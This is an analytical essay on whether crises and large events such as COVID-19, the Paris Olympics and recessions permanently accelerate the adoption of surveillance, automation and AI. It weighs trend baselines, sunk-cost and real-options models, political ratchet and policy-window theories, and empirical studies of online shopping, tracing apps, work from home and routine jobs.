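# Crises and exceptional events as accelerants of permanent AI adoption

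## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Pandemics, wars, terrorist attacks, recessions and very large planned events such as the Olympic Games temporarily suspend normal procedures, and governments and firms often introduce monitoring and automation technology during them. France legalised algorithmic video surveillance as an "experiment" ahead of the 2024 Paris Olympics, and a 2026 law extends it to 2030, according to *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), a critical account by the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net. This surveillance uses software that analyses camera images in real time to detect set events such as a crowd surge. Germany put its Corona-Warn-App, which alerted people who had been near someone infected with COVID-19, into hibernation on 1 June 2023 after almost three years. The German Federal Government's *Corona-Warn-App to go into hibernation mode* lists rising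 immunity and a return to normal public life among the reasons.

Many writers on surveillance treat the French outcome as the rule. Mamulashvili, a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, writes that temporary measures "almost never" disappear once an emergency fades. That view combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the event speeds up adoption, which means regular use of a technology by a firm, a government or the public, not just its purchase. The second is that the adoption lasts after the event. The third is that the adoption would not have happened without the event.

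The last one is easy to overlook in the French case. La Quadrature du Net itself reports that companies and politicians had worked together for years to legalise algorithmic video surveillance, and that French supermarkets keep installing similar software although the country's highest administrative court and its data-protection authority have both found it illegal. The Olympic Games did not prompt the supermarkets to do this. France might have had the technology on its streets by 2030 anyway, in which case the Games changed little besides the date.

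### The pre-crisis trend

The natural benchmark for judging these claims is the pre-crisis trend, meaning the level of use that growth at the old pace would have produced. Suppose 10% of firms use a technology and the share grows by 2 points a year. A crisis lifts it to 20% within the first year, and five years after the start it stands at 21%. A before-and-after comparison would show a lasting doubling, but use is only one point above the 20% that the old trend would have reached by then. In the first year the gap between actual use and the trend was 8 points (20% against 12%), so an eighth of it remains.

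Four outcomes are possible, and the same invented numbers separate them.

| Use of the technology | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-crisis trend, no event | 12% | 14% | 20% |
| Ratchet effect | 20% | 22% | 28% |
| Pull-forward | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| Reversal | 20% | 14% | 20% |
| Crisis shift | 12% | 14% | 20%, but of different products |

In a ratchet effect, use or power rises during the crisis and stays above the trend afterwards. In a pull-forward, adoption that would have happened anyway happens sooner. For example, firms reach 20% adoption four years early, and then the trend catches up. In a reversal, use falls back to the trend or below it after the event. A crisis shift changes which technologies people adopt without raising the overall pace of adoption, as when a hospital spends its fixed equipment budget on video consultations and postpones buying a surgical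 robot.

Pull-forward and reversal can end at the same level of adoption, so telling them apart requires measurements from the intervening years as well as a late one. A ratchet also can't be established while the crisis is still going on. In *The Virus of State Surveillance*, Tréguer wrote of "the ratchet effect currently sweeping polities across the world", referring to measures from the spring of 2020. That was a forecast, since nobody could yet know which of those measures would outlast the pandemic.

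### Two habits from the same pandemic

Online shopping is the best-measured test of the benchmark. In *Back to Trend*, Alcedo, Cavallo and colleagues (2022) used Mastercard transactions from 47 economies between January 2018 and April 2023. For each economy, they fitted a straight line to the online share of card spending in 2018 and 2019 and extended it forward. On average, the online share peaked 57% above its 2019 level. By April 2023 it was still 16% above the pre-pandemic level, but the trend alone accounted for all but about one point of that increase. When they weighted economies by spending, the gap between the actual share and the trend shrank from 3.1 percentage points at the peak to 0.6, about a fifth of its peak size.

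Results varied widely around the average. Bahrain, Croatia and Slovenia ended far above their trends, while Costa Rica and Somalia ended far below theirs. Sectors also differed, with drug stores and clothing shops above trend and hotels and recreation below it. This sector pattern resembles a crisis shift.

The choice of measure also matters. Alcedo and colleagues tracked the online share of spending because total spending was fluctuating. In Brazil, online spending fell in the first months of the pandemic, but total spending fell by a larger percentage, so the online share rose.

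Anyone can repeat the exercise with official U.S. figures. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026), the online share of retail sales rose from 11.2% at the end of 2019 to 16.3% in the second quarter of 2020, fell to 14.2% two years later, and reached 17.1% by the second quarter of 2026. A straight line through the eight quarters of 2018 and 2019 rises about one point a year and gives 17.3% for that last quarter, slightly above the actual figure. A line starting in 2015, when growth was slower, gives 16.5%, slightly below it. Whether the United States shows a small ratchet effect or none therefore depends on the baseline, but relative to either line, most of the original jump of about 5 points has disappeared.

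New technologies often spread slowly, then fast, then slowly again, so a straight line extrapolated from the fast stretch will overshoot. Alcedo and colleagues had to cap their extrapolations for airlines and travel agencies, where the projected online share would otherwise have passed 100%.

Judging too early misled people more than baselines did. In April 2021, Fortune (2021) judged the end of the pandemic "unlikely to pull back the digital spending boom". Companies hired on the same belief. Marketplace Pulse's trade analysis *E-Commerce Finally Returns to Its COVID Peak* reports that Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, doubled its workforce and Amazon added 427,300 employees in ten months, and that both later made large layoffs. Even careful early readings went wrong. *Pandemic's e-commerce surge proves less persistent, more varied* (Alcedo, Cavallo and colleagues, 2022), which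 used data up to September 2021, found about half of economies still above trend and named restaurants among the sectors where the change seemed to be lasting. In data up to April 2023, 30% of economies were above trend, and restaurants and bars, whose online share had risen from 7.3% to 32.6% at the peak, were below theirs.

Work from home, by contrast, has lasted. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *SWAA September 2026 Updates*, estimate from a monthly survey that about 26% of paid full days in the United States in July 2026 were worked at home. They put the permanent increase at almost 40 years of pre-pandemic growth, which is a ratchet on any baseline. Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Persistence of Work from Home*, surveyed 40 countries and found that rates among college-educated employees surged, partly receded and then stabilised after 2022. Still, among Americans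 with graduate degrees, the share of days worked at home fell from 36.0% in 2023 to 32.7% in the first part of 2026.

After the same shock, one habit returned almost completely to its earlier trend, while another stayed well above its own. A general claim that crises make technology adoption permanent, or that they don't, has to account for both outcomes.

### What exactly persists

"It stayed" can refer to at least five different things.

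Legal authority is the easiest to check because it is written down. Burman (2020), in *Intrusive Pandemic-Era Monitoring Is the Same Old Surveillance State*, argues that new legal powers, or the removal of checks on old ones, mark a real expansion of the state, but heavier use of existing powers does not. Burman's tests are whether government spending rises, whether legal powers grow, and whether the new powers are temporary or permanent. By these tests, most governments had not expanded their surveillance powers by May 2020, regardless of what their apps did. The historian Robert Higgs described state power as ratcheting up in emergencies, but Burman draws on his work for an exception, the American crash of the 1890s, when the government largely did not intervene.

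Equipment can outlast the authority to use it. Cameras stay on their poles, and putting the Corona-Warn-App into hibernation did not delete it from anyone's phone. Stored data can outlast both the equipment and the authority, and it remains available for purposes nobody had in mind when it was collected. Institutional inertia sets in when an agency has built the new capability into its budgets, workflows and performance targets, and Mamulashvili gives this inertia a central role in making temporary surveillance permanent. People may also keep scanning a code or accepting a camera out of habit after the rule that required it has lapsed.

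In practice, firms can keep the equipment for selling online after customers return to buying in person. Alcedo and colleagues found that "firm capability", the proportion of active firms that had ever sold online, kept rising while the online share of spending was falling back. This measure tends to rise because it still counts active firms that have stopped selling online.

In Mamulashvili's own account, COVID-19 left behind something even vaguer than an app or database, a precedent for seeing large-scale data collection as a form of care. That may well be right, but it is very hard to test because a precedent leaves little trace until someone invokes it. An argument that switches from apps to precedents whenever the apps close also cannot be refuted, so a fair test has to specify in advance what is supposed to last.

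A system can also persist through function creep, in which it is later used for purposes other than the one it was introduced for. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines the term more narrowly, as a change in a data-processing system's proper activity that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. The change is hard to perceive because each step looks like a small extension, even though together the steps produce a different system. The AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, has responded to such definitions by arguing that they make creep look like an exception arising from a system's technical properties, when repurposing is how algorithmic systems normally operate, for political as much as technical reasons.

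People often disagree about whether creep has occurred. In the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, an amendment to move the end of the video experiment from 2027 to 2030 came with an assurance that the purposes would stay strictly the same. La Quadrature du Net points out that the 2026 law lets police use the software around buildings permanently exposed to serious risks, whereas previously they could use it only at one-off events. Both can be true, because the software may detect the same things in many more places for much longer. Whether that makes it a different system is a matter of judgement.

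### The systems nobody writes about

Mamulashvili's "almost never" is a claim about frequency, but the essay supports it with examples of systems that lasted or might last. These examples are subject to selection bias, because surviving systems are more likely to be written about than dismantled ones. Suppose governments bring in 100 systems during a crisis and 20 survive. If writers describe 15 of the survivors and 5 of the 80 that closed, someone who reads every account will conclude that three in four systems become permanent, when the true figure is one in five.

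The remedy is to start from a full list made before anyone knew the outcome. For contact tracing, *The evolving ecosystem of COVID-19 contact tracing applications* (Levy and Stewart, 2021) provides one, a catalogue of 152 apps compiled during the pandemic. Many such systems closed with little notice. Colorado's phone alerts ended in May 2023 with a message inviting users to delete their data, and The Colorado Sun (2023) reported similar shutdowns across the country. Britain's app had 31 million downloads, but only a little over 100,000 of them came in 2023, before it closed that April (The Conversation, 2023). Switzerland ended its app for good in September 2023, citing a legal duty to shut the system down once the pandemic no longer required it (Swiss Federal Office of Public Health, *SwissCovid app*).

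The bias can also run the other way. Tracing apps are unusually easy to count and had an obvious expiry date, while a clause that extends data retention by a year or a camera contract that renews automatically may never be listed.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain why a temporary shock might leave technology in place and where to expect it, but it cannot show how often this happens. Statistical studies of firms cover many adopters at once and can measure the change in pace, but firms hit hard by a crisis usually differ from firms that escaped it. Natural experiments compare places affected by a flood or a change in the law with similar places that were not, and they come closest to showing what would have happened otherwise. However, their settings are narrow, and a finding about farms may not apply to police cameras. Case records of deployed systems show who renewed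 a law, who paid and who objected, but they usually lack a comparison case and are subject to selection bias. Surveys record what people say they would accept at one moment, often while frightened. Forecasts concern things for which no data exist, so they can be no better than the evidence and assumptions behind them.

### Planned and unplanned events

An Olympic host has years of notice. Officials can write the law beforehand, as France did the year before its Games, and companies can prepare their bids. The notice and the known closing date make it easy to attach a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it. But long notice also makes the benchmark unreliable, because adoption may start climbing as soon as a city wins the Games, and a trend measured over the two years before the opening ceremony would already include part of the effect. Hosts also choose to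 bid for the Games, and a government that wants new cameras may see the Games as an occasion to buy them.

An unplanned event gives researchers a clearer baseline, but its effects are harder to isolate. The pandemic brought lockdowns and government transfers at once, and Alcedo and colleagues found that the combination helped drive online spending. It can also be unclear when an event ends. Burman argues that a pandemic has a recognisable end, whereas the threat of terrorism after September 2001 offered a continuing reason to keep new powers.

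### Which technologies count as AI here

AI here covers a wide range of systems. Video analytics includes the French software and facial recognition, which matches a face in an image to a stored identity. Automated moderation removes or demotes online posts without a human decision. Firms use learning systems to automate tasks, and armies use them to pick out targets. The range also includes language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can write, answer questions and produce code, and agents, which are language models set up to carry out long tasks on their own with software tools.

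Much of the evidence concerns none of these. Contact-tracing apps compared Bluetooth signals by fixed rules, many industrial robots repeat programmed movements, and working from home does not require AI. These cases are useful because enough time has passed to see what happened afterwards. Applying them to AI agents means reasoning by analogy, and the analogy weakens as the technologies grow less alike. For example, a city has to buy and mount cameras, while a firm can start using a language model in an afternoon and drop it just as quickly.

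Language models also make the benchmark harder to set. Barrero and colleagues find that the share of Americans who use generative AI, for their jobs and outside them, has risen since December 2024 without a pandemic to push it. When use is already rising, a crisis that coincides with a further rise will look like its cause. Similarly, AI use in their survey is highest among people who split their week between home and office, but those workers also earn the most, so the pattern doesn't establish that hybrid work, a pandemic habit, encourages AI use.

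## Theories of why a temporary shock leaves technology in place

If a crisis only made a technology more useful for a while, use would fall back once the crisis ended. Use stays high only if the crisis also changed something that doesn't change back, such as money already spent, the price of equipment, what people know about the technology, the law, or what voters will tolerate. Economists have mostly studied spending, prices and knowledge, while political scientists and historians have studied laws and opinion.

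### A simple cost model

A sunk cost is money that the owner can't recover by stopping. Suppose a city is considering a camera system that costs K once to install and c a year to run. The system yields benefits worth b a year in normal times and B a year in a crisis, and the interest rate is r. A net benefit of b − c a year for ever is worth (b − c)/r today, so in normal times the city buys only if

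(b − c)/r > K, which is the same as b > c + rK.

Once the city has installed the system, it cannot recover K, so it keeps running the system whenever b > c. The threshold for buying the system is higher by rK. When b falls between the two thresholds, a city that already has the system keeps running it, but a city without it would not buy it.

If a system has a purchase cost of K = 100, an annual running cost of c = 10 and an interest rate of r = 5%, a city buys it when the normal annual benefit, b, is above 15 and keeps it when b is above 10. A two-year crisis then raises the annual benefit to B = 80. The net gain is 70 a year, or 140 over the crisis (about 130 with discounting). This exceeds the purchase cost even if the system is worthless afterwards, so every city buys. Some years later, K falls to 60, which lowers the threshold for buying to 13.

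| Benefit in normal times | Before the crisis | After the crisis | If there had been no crisis | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b = 8 | City does not buy | City switches it off | City never buys | Reversal |
| b = 12 | City does not buy | City keeps it | City never buys | Ratchet effect |
| b = 14 | City does not buy | City keeps it | City buys when K falls to 60 | Pull-forward |

The cities with b = 12 and b = 14 show the same observable behavior. They differ only in what they would have done without the crisis, so no one can tell a ratchet effect from a pull-forward using only a list of surviving systems. The city with b = 12 is also behaving sensibly, since it gets 12 a year for 10. Persistence alone therefore doesn't show that anyone exploited the emergency.

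The model assumes that the system lasts forever. If it wears out, the city with b = 12 will not pay even 60 for another, so the ratchet effect lasts only as long as the equipment. Renewal dates therefore provide a sharp test of the sunk-cost theory. If owners keep replacing equipment that they would never have bought in normal times, something other than sunk cost explains why it stays.

The theory also explains less when the gap, whose width is rK, is narrow. When a firm rents software by the month, K consists mostly of the cost of training staff and rewriting procedures. If K is 10, the gap runs only from 10 to 10.5, and almost any user who stays would have been willing to start without the shock. Sunk costs may therefore explain why installed cameras stay in use, but they can't explain much about why people keep habits that cost little to start.

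### What else a crisis can change

A forced trial can lead a firm to keep a technology that it would not have adopted even if installation were free. Suppose running costs are 10 and the firm believes the benefit b is 9 when it is really 16. The firm would not try the technology by choice, but if a crisis makes it do so, it discovers its mistake and carries on. The opposite surprise is just as possible, and a firm that expected 12 and got 8 will stop. If learning is the cause, the people who keep using a technology should be the ones whose experience beat their expectations. A trial in an emergency can also mislead, since a video consultation may seem excellent when the alternative is no consultation.

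The technology may also improve because more people use it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models buyers choosing between technologies that each get better as adoption grows. Early chance events can then lock an economy into one technology, which need not be the best, and ordinary taxes or subsidies won't easily undo the choice. In some markets, a technology becomes more useful to each user because others use it too. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of railway track gauges, where a gauge is worth more to a railway if more of its connecting lines use the same one.

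Suppose one messaging system is worth 12 to a new user, and a rival is worth 10 plus 1 for every ten people already on it. If an emergency order puts 50 people on the rival, it becomes worth 15 to the next user, who then joins it too. Its lead grows as more people join.

The standard illustration is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David made famous in 1985. IIASA, the research institute that published Arthur's early working paper, presents both QWERTY and the VHS videotape format as inferior winners. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis weakened the keyboard case in 1990 by arguing that the evidence for the superiority of the rival Dvorak layout was poor. Lock-in can still occur when the winner was as good as its original rivals. It requires that users stay when something better becomes available at a similar price, so quick switching would refute it.

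In Arthur's theory, every buyer chooses one of several competing technologies, so the theory applies most directly when a crisis shifts buyers from one technology to another. It explains a rise in overall use only where the losing alternative is an older method, such as paper forms, that becomes harder to use as others abandon it.

A crisis can also change what inventors work on. John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when an input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it, so a war or an epidemic that makes workers scarce should encourage labour-saving machines. Daron Acemoglu later showed that scarce labour encourages innovation that lowers the value of an extra worker and discourages innovation that raises it. The theory would be wrong if labour shortages left the mix of new inventions unchanged.

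Where this theory holds, the effects can last because nobody forgets the invention when workers return. In the cost model, suppose the shortage itself prompted the work that cut K from 100 to 60. Without the crisis, K would have stayed at 100 and the city with b = 14 would never have bought the system, so its purchase then counts as a ratchet effect. Cities that bought nothing during the crisis may also adopt the cheaper system later.

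In 1998, Philippe Aghion and Gilles Saint-Paul set out a different mechanism, which applies to recessions. Reorganising a factory interrupts production, and lost production costs less when customers are scarce. If installing a machine costs 100 plus a month's earnings, and those earnings are 10 in a boom and 3 in a slump, the full price falls from 110 to 103. At 5% interest, that lowers the threshold for buying from 15.5 to 15.15. Only firms in this narrow range change their decision, and many of them would have bought in a later slow period anyway, so the mechanism mostly affects the timing of adoption. The theory would be wrong if firms reorganised as readily at full capacity as with idle plant.

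### Why uncertainty can stop firms from buying

The argument so far assumes that every buyer knows what b will be after the crisis. In practice, a crisis makes the future harder to predict, which makes an irreversible purchase risky. Pindyck (2005), in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, describes how firms that invest when market conditions are unpredictable incur an opportunity cost, because they give up the option to wait and learn more.

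This cost is easy to underestimate. In an example with the same K = 100, c = 10 and r = 5%, b is 17 this year and will settle permanently at either 24 or 10 next year, with equal odds. The average of 17 is above the threshold of 15, so a firm following the simple rule buys now, for an average gain of 40 after paying for the system. A firm that waits a year buys only if b turns out to be 24, when the system is worth 280 and costs 100. Waiting is therefore worth half of that 180 gain, discounted by a year, or about 86, which is more than twice the value of buying now.

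Waiting is better because the firm avoids spending 100 in the bad case. The size of the payoff in the good case doesn't affect the choice, since a firm that waited would buy then too. Ben Bernanke called this the "bad news principle" in 1983.

If a one-year crisis raises this year's benefit from 17 to 80 and nothing else changes, buying at once is worth 100, against 86 for waiting, so the firm buys. It would wait unless this year's benefit exceeded 65. A hospital in an epidemic may well be above its equivalent threshold, whereas a manufacturer in a recession faces more uncertainty, and its benefit from the machine is no larger and probably smaller. The same theory can therefore predict a rush to adopt in one crisis and a freeze in another. To test the theory, researchers need to compare purchases by how reversible they are. If uncertainty cuts spending on equipment that firms can easily resell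 as much as spending on equipment they can't, the option to wait doesn't explain the cuts.

From 1989 onwards, Avinash Dixit combined waiting and sunk costs in one theory of entry and exit. In his model the benefit fluctuates continuously, and this uncertainty makes a firm more reluctant both to enter and to leave. It enters only when the benefit is well above the running cost plus interest on the sunk cost of entry. Once in, it stays even when the benefit drops somewhat below the running cost, because if it left, it would have to pay the entry cost again to return when conditions recovered. Economists call this hysteresis, an effect that remains after its cause has gone.

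For the city with b = 8, this can overturn the reversal in the table. Keeping the cameras on loses 2 a year, while scrapping them means paying 60 for new ones if a similar crisis comes. If p is the yearly chance of such a crisis, keeping them is cheaper when 60p > 2, or p > 1/30. A city that expects a comparable emergency every 20 years should therefore keep the cameras even though they lose money in every ordinary year. Mothballing them can reduce the yearly loss, which is one way to understand Germany's decision to hibernate its tracing app.

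However, uncertainty does not always favour keeping a technology. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a working paper from the U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research, confirms that the gap tends to widen with sunk costs, but finds that more persistent shocks make well-entrenched firms more likely to exit. Firms have less reason to wait out bad conditions that are likely to last.

### Who decides and who pays

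In this model, the city is a single actor that buys, pays and benefits. In real systems, the vendor, the official and the people under the cameras have different interests.

The vendor may receive most of the 10 a year in running costs. If the yearly benefit b is 8, the city gains only 2 a year by cancelling, so the vendor has more reason to fight for the contract than the city has to end it. Officials also risk blame if they remove a safeguard and an attack follows, but risk little by keeping it. If avoiding that blame is worth more than 2 a year to the person deciding, the system stays. Keeping the system looks sensible for a city with b = 12, but if the people filmed lose privacy worth 5 a year, the running costs and lost privacy total 15, which exceeds the benefit.

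Viola, in *Expansion and Entrenchment of the National Security State after Crises*, finds a combination of such interests in the United States after the attacks of September 2001. President Obama promised to roll back key parts of his predecessor's security state but had little success. Viola attributes this to three groups with a stake in keeping it: a fearful public, bureaucrats whose work creates the need for more of it, and private contractors. Each group's demands strengthen those of the others. In terms of the cost model, the crisis created or organised groups that would lose from a reversal. Evidence that programmes with large contractors and agencies close as readily as those without them would count against this explanation.

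### Higgs and the growth of government

Robert Higgs gave the best-known political version of the ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a study of the growth of American government in the twentieth century. The book divides an episode into five stages: normality before the crisis, expansion, maturity, retrenchment, and normality afterwards (quoted in Lanke 2014). Higgs assumed that government grows in normal times too. He argued that retrenchment is real but incomplete, and that government then stays above its old growth path indefinitely, presumably until the next crisis. He considered staying above that path critical, because if government returned to it, the episode would have been transitory.

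Higgs wanted to measure the scope of government authority over economic decisions, which spending figures capture badly. Hiring more soldiers at market wages makes a government bigger but doesn't give it a new kind of power, the way drafting them does.

The military draft also shows why, in Higgs's account, government authority expands. People in an emergency want the government to act quickly and accept less debate, which leaves officials freer to follow their own preferences. But support falls as costs become visible, and taxes are very visible. Commands hide the cost by shifting it onto the people who must obey them. Surveillance can work the same way. When a government orders phone companies to store call records, or restaurants to scan customers' codes, it gains a capability, but much of the cost never appears in its budget.

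Many writers, including Viola, attribute the incomplete retrenchment to agencies and their clients. Higgs agreed that these matter but thought them insufficient, because court doctrine and legislation change as well. He thought the missing part was ideology. People who live through emergency controls find that some of the warnings were exaggerated, and some build careers inside the new system. Officials get better at running it, while people learn little about how to improve the market arrangements it replaced. Higgs compared this to technological change, in which experience with one technique leads to improvements in that same technique.

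One of Higgs's examples suggests how to test whether a crisis leaves a precedent behind. During the First World War, the War Labor Board supported workers' right to organise and bargain collectively. The board was gone by 1933, but nearly identical provisions appeared in the National Industrial Recovery Act of that year and the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. Someone counting only surviving agencies would conclude that the wartime change had been reversed, but the shared wording is evidence that the later laws drew on it. Comparing the wording of laws could also help trace a surveillance power from one law to the next.

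The theory would be wrong if government authority regularly returned to its old path after crises, or if lasting expansions occurred without any change in what people think government may do. Testing it by comparing countries is harder. In a blog discussion on Econlib (2014), commenters argued over Sweden, which built a large government without fighting in either world war. One replied that the crises had affected Sweden anyway and that its figures show only partial retrenchment after the Second World War. That may be true, but if neutral countries count as crisis countries, few are left for comparison. Researchers need to define a crisis before they look at the growth of government.

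The theory also has to account for rules designed to stop the ratchet. In Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* (2020), the legal scholar Chrystie Swiney reviewed the COVID-19 emergency orders of nearly 60 democracies and found sunset clauses in over 90% of them, mostly lasting between 15 days and three months. Virtually all of these governments had extended their orders by June 2020. These extensions show that a sunset clause forces a government to decide whether to renew its powers but doesn't prevent it from renewing them.

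### Peacock and Wiseman and the tolerable tax

An older theory starts from what voters will pay in tax. In *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom*, Peacock and Wiseman (1961) set out to explain why British government spending rose from 9% of national product in 1890 to 37% in 1955, and why it rose in jumps. Spending peaked around wars and then settled above its prewar level.

Peacock and Wiseman argued that in settled times people have fairly fixed ideas about a reasonable tax rate, and these hold spending down even when voters would like more services. A major war makes higher taxes acceptable, and the new rates remain acceptable afterwards, which they called the displacement effect. It is, they wrote, "harder to get the saddle on the horse than to keep it there". They also described an "inspection effect", in which war exposes problems that few people had noticed and so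 gives governments a reason to spend the extra revenue. For instance, wartime bombing made it necessary to replace Britain's voluntary hospital services, and the National Health Service followed.

Peacock and Wiseman tested the displacement explanation by elimination. They adjusted the spending series for population and prices, looked at unemployment, and then removed war pensions, debt interest and other war-related costs, and finally peacetime defence. The peaks and plateaus remained. If the plateaus had vanished at any of these steps, displacement would not have been needed to explain them. In the same analysis, Peacock and Wiseman found no permanent upward shift in spending that they could attribute to slumps, though they allowed that the Great Depression might have changed attitudes. They also did not claim that upheavals inevitably raise spending permanently.

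The evidence for a general rule was thin because the series included only two world wars. *The Displacement Hypothesis and Government Spending in the United Kingdom* later extended the data back to 1836 and identified four occasions when displacement may have occurred. Four cases in well over a century still suggest that the theory applies to rare and very large shocks. It would be a stretch to apply it to an Olympic Games, which barely affects the tax rate. The theory applies to technology only by analogy, with tolerance of surveillance replacing tolerance of taxes, and the analogy requires evidence that tolerance rose during the event and remained higher afterward.

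### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon studied an earlier step, how an idea gets onto a government's agenda. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three largely separate streams: problems that demand attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections and the national mood. A policy window is a short period in which all three can be joined. A crisis can open one by making a problem impossible to ignore. According to the Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, the window closes when the crisis passes, the problem seems fixed, key people leave or no single proposal emerges.

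Policy windows are short and rarely leave time to design anything, so the advantage goes to people who already have a proposal. Kingdon called them policy entrepreneurs, who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). Crisis technology should therefore usually be older than the crisis. The French camera software fits this pattern, since it had backers long before the Olympic Games. This also makes a pull-forward more likely than it first appears, because a proposal with patient backers might well have been adopted in the next window instead.

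Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, reduce the theory to the hypothesis that agenda change is more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready to be joined, and an entrepreneur promotes the change. They report that 645 English-language journal articles applied the framework between 2000 and 2022, the vast majority of them case studies, and they acknowledge an old criticism that researchers using it tell stories instead of testing hypotheses. Researchers can easily find a window after a law has passed. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that most windows close before anyone can exploit them, so a fair test has to count the missed windows too. The hypothesis would be false if crises with a ready proposal and an active promoter led to change no more often than quiet periods did.

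A law can also pass without the technology coming into regular use. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption as successful once a government formally adopts an idea as policy. A law that legalises camera software meets that definition even if no city installs the software.

Later researchers have extended Kingdon's framework to how policies end, and their work suggests why crisis technology stays in place. Abolishing a programme, like introducing one, takes a recognised problem, a worked-out alternative and a favourable political moment. The crisis supplied these when the technology was introduced, but its end does not supply them again, because attention has moved elsewhere by then. If this is right, governments would drop crisis technology mostly after new events such as a scandal, a court ruling or a change of government, and seldom just because the original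 danger has faded. A sunset clause puts the question back on the agenda without such an event, but its date is known in advance, so people who want to keep the system can also prepare.

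## Recessions, COVID-19 and automation in firms: the statistical studies

In theory, a recession could speed up or slow down automation. Firms lose less output by reorganising when machines and staff are idle, but an uncertain future gives them reason to wait. Economists have studied this using job losses, job advertisements, investment records, patents and interviews with managers, and the results from the United States and Europe conflict.

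### Routine jobs in American recessions

Much of this research concerns routine jobs, such as typing or assembly-line work, in which people repeat tasks that follow set procedures. Computers and machines have replaced many of these workers while making skilled work more valuable. Economists call this process routine-biased technological change and long assumed it was gradual. Jaimovich and Siu (2012), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found that essentially all the loss of routine jobs in the United States happened during economic downturns. The same occupations accounted for the country's "jobless recoveries", in which output recovers after a recession but employment lags.

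The timing of job losses is weak evidence of when firms adopted the technology. During a boom, a bank might install software that can do the work of 20 clerks, but keep the clerks until the next recession. Employment figures would then show 20 routine jobs lost in a recession, although the bank had been using the software for years. The figures also cannot rule out that the recession only brought forward dismissals that would have happened two years later anyway.

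*Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Hershbein and Kahn, 2016) looked more directly at what firms were doing. It used nearly 100 million American job advertisements, which Burning Glass Technologies had gathered from some 40,000 job boards and company websites in 2007 and from 2010 to 2015. It compared metropolitan areas that lost many jobs in the Great Recession of 2007–09 with areas that lost fewer. In hard-hit areas, the share of advertisements that required education or experience rose by about 5 percentage points (16%) relative to other areas. The share that required cognitive or computer skills rose by 2 to 3 points (8–12%).

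Hershbein and Kahn found that most of the increase in employers' requirements remained at the end of 2015, when most measures of local labour-market strength had returned to their old levels. The firms that raised their requirements early in the recovery were also the ones that kept them high. Higher requirements don't have to mean new technology, because employers can be choosier when many people are looking for work. But if that were the whole explanation, the requirements should have come down as unemployment fell.

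Records of computer purchases show a similar pattern. After the recession, but not before it, hard-hit areas adopted more personal computers than other areas. Firms that invested more in computers or other equipment were more likely to ask for more skills.

The effect differed by type of work. In production jobs, layoffs rose sharply in the hard-hit areas and employment stayed low, while skill requirements hardly changed. Clerical, administrative and sales jobs in those areas did not decline relative to other areas. Their wages and employment grew modestly, but employers raised the skill requirements.

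According to the Richmond Fed's (2018) summary of this research, Hershbein and Kahn favour the explanation that recessions close unproductive firms and leave the market to modern ones. That may be part of the explanation, but the same firms raised their requirements and kept them high, which suggests that surviving firms also reorganised.

This is the best American evidence that a recession can produce a ratchet effect. Its main limitation is that it only compares areas with each other, so it can't establish that the country as a whole adopted technology faster than it would have without the recession. The comparison would look the same if the recession had slowed computer buying everywhere, but least in the hard-hit areas. The advertisements also cover only one year before the crisis, so the claim that the areas were not already diverging depends mainly on the computer records.

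It is less clear whether the higher requirements lasted beyond 2015. According to the job site Indeed's Hiring Lab, the share of American job postings that mention no formal education requirement rose from 48% in 2019 to 52% at the start of 2024. Postings that ask for at least a bachelor's degree fell the most. These national figures do not separate out the areas that the Great Recession hit hardest, but they show that employers can lower requirements again. They also show that job postings are an imperfect guide to technology, since few firms would have removed their computers over the same years.

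### The opposite result in Western Europe

Rabensteiner and Guschanski (2025), in *Do recessions accelerate routine-biased technological change in Western Europe?*, asked the same question about 15 countries. They used household surveys to calculate total working hours in each occupation and industry, and scored occupations by how repetitive and structured their tasks are. They then compared industries whose output fell steeply between 2007 and 2009 with industries that were less affected.

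The growth of routine jobs relative to other jobs was up to about 2 percentage points a year higher in the hard-hit industries than in less affected ones, and the difference persisted for years after the recession. Before 2007, routine employment had followed similar paths in both groups. If the recession had sped up automation, routine jobs should have declined faster in the hard-hit industries.

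A coincidence could still have produced this result, for example if many routine workers in one country's construction industry had retired just as the recession arrived. Rabensteiner and Guschanski therefore also predicted each European industry's losses from those of the same industry in the United States, which local retirements in Europe could not have affected. The estimated effect was larger when they used these predicted losses.

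Investment fell as well. By 2010 the capital stock of a hard-hit industry had grown about 3% less since 2007 than that of a lightly hit one, and the gap remained statistically significant until 2013. The gap in computers and other information technology reached about 10% in 2012, but that estimate is imprecise, and the industries converged afterwards. So the recession seems to have delayed spending on information technology in Europe without lowering it permanently.

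The United States and Europe may differ less than these results suggest. Hershbein and Kahn found that clerical, administrative and sales jobs held up in hard-hit American areas, so a count of all routine jobs there would not have shown a uniform collapse either. The results conflict mainly on investment. Firms in hard-hit American areas bought relatively more computers, while those in hard-hit European industries bought relatively less equipment.

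Rabensteiner and Guschanski attribute the difference to labour regulation. A recession makes it cheaper for an American firm to dismiss workers and reorganise. Where the law or a collective agreement fixes the cost of dismissal, a recession changes that cost much less, while weak demand and uncertainty still discourage investment. They find that the recession reduced routine jobs more, relative to other jobs, in European countries with looser regulation. They also point out that American recessions did not speed up the loss of routine jobs before the 1980s, when unions were stronger.

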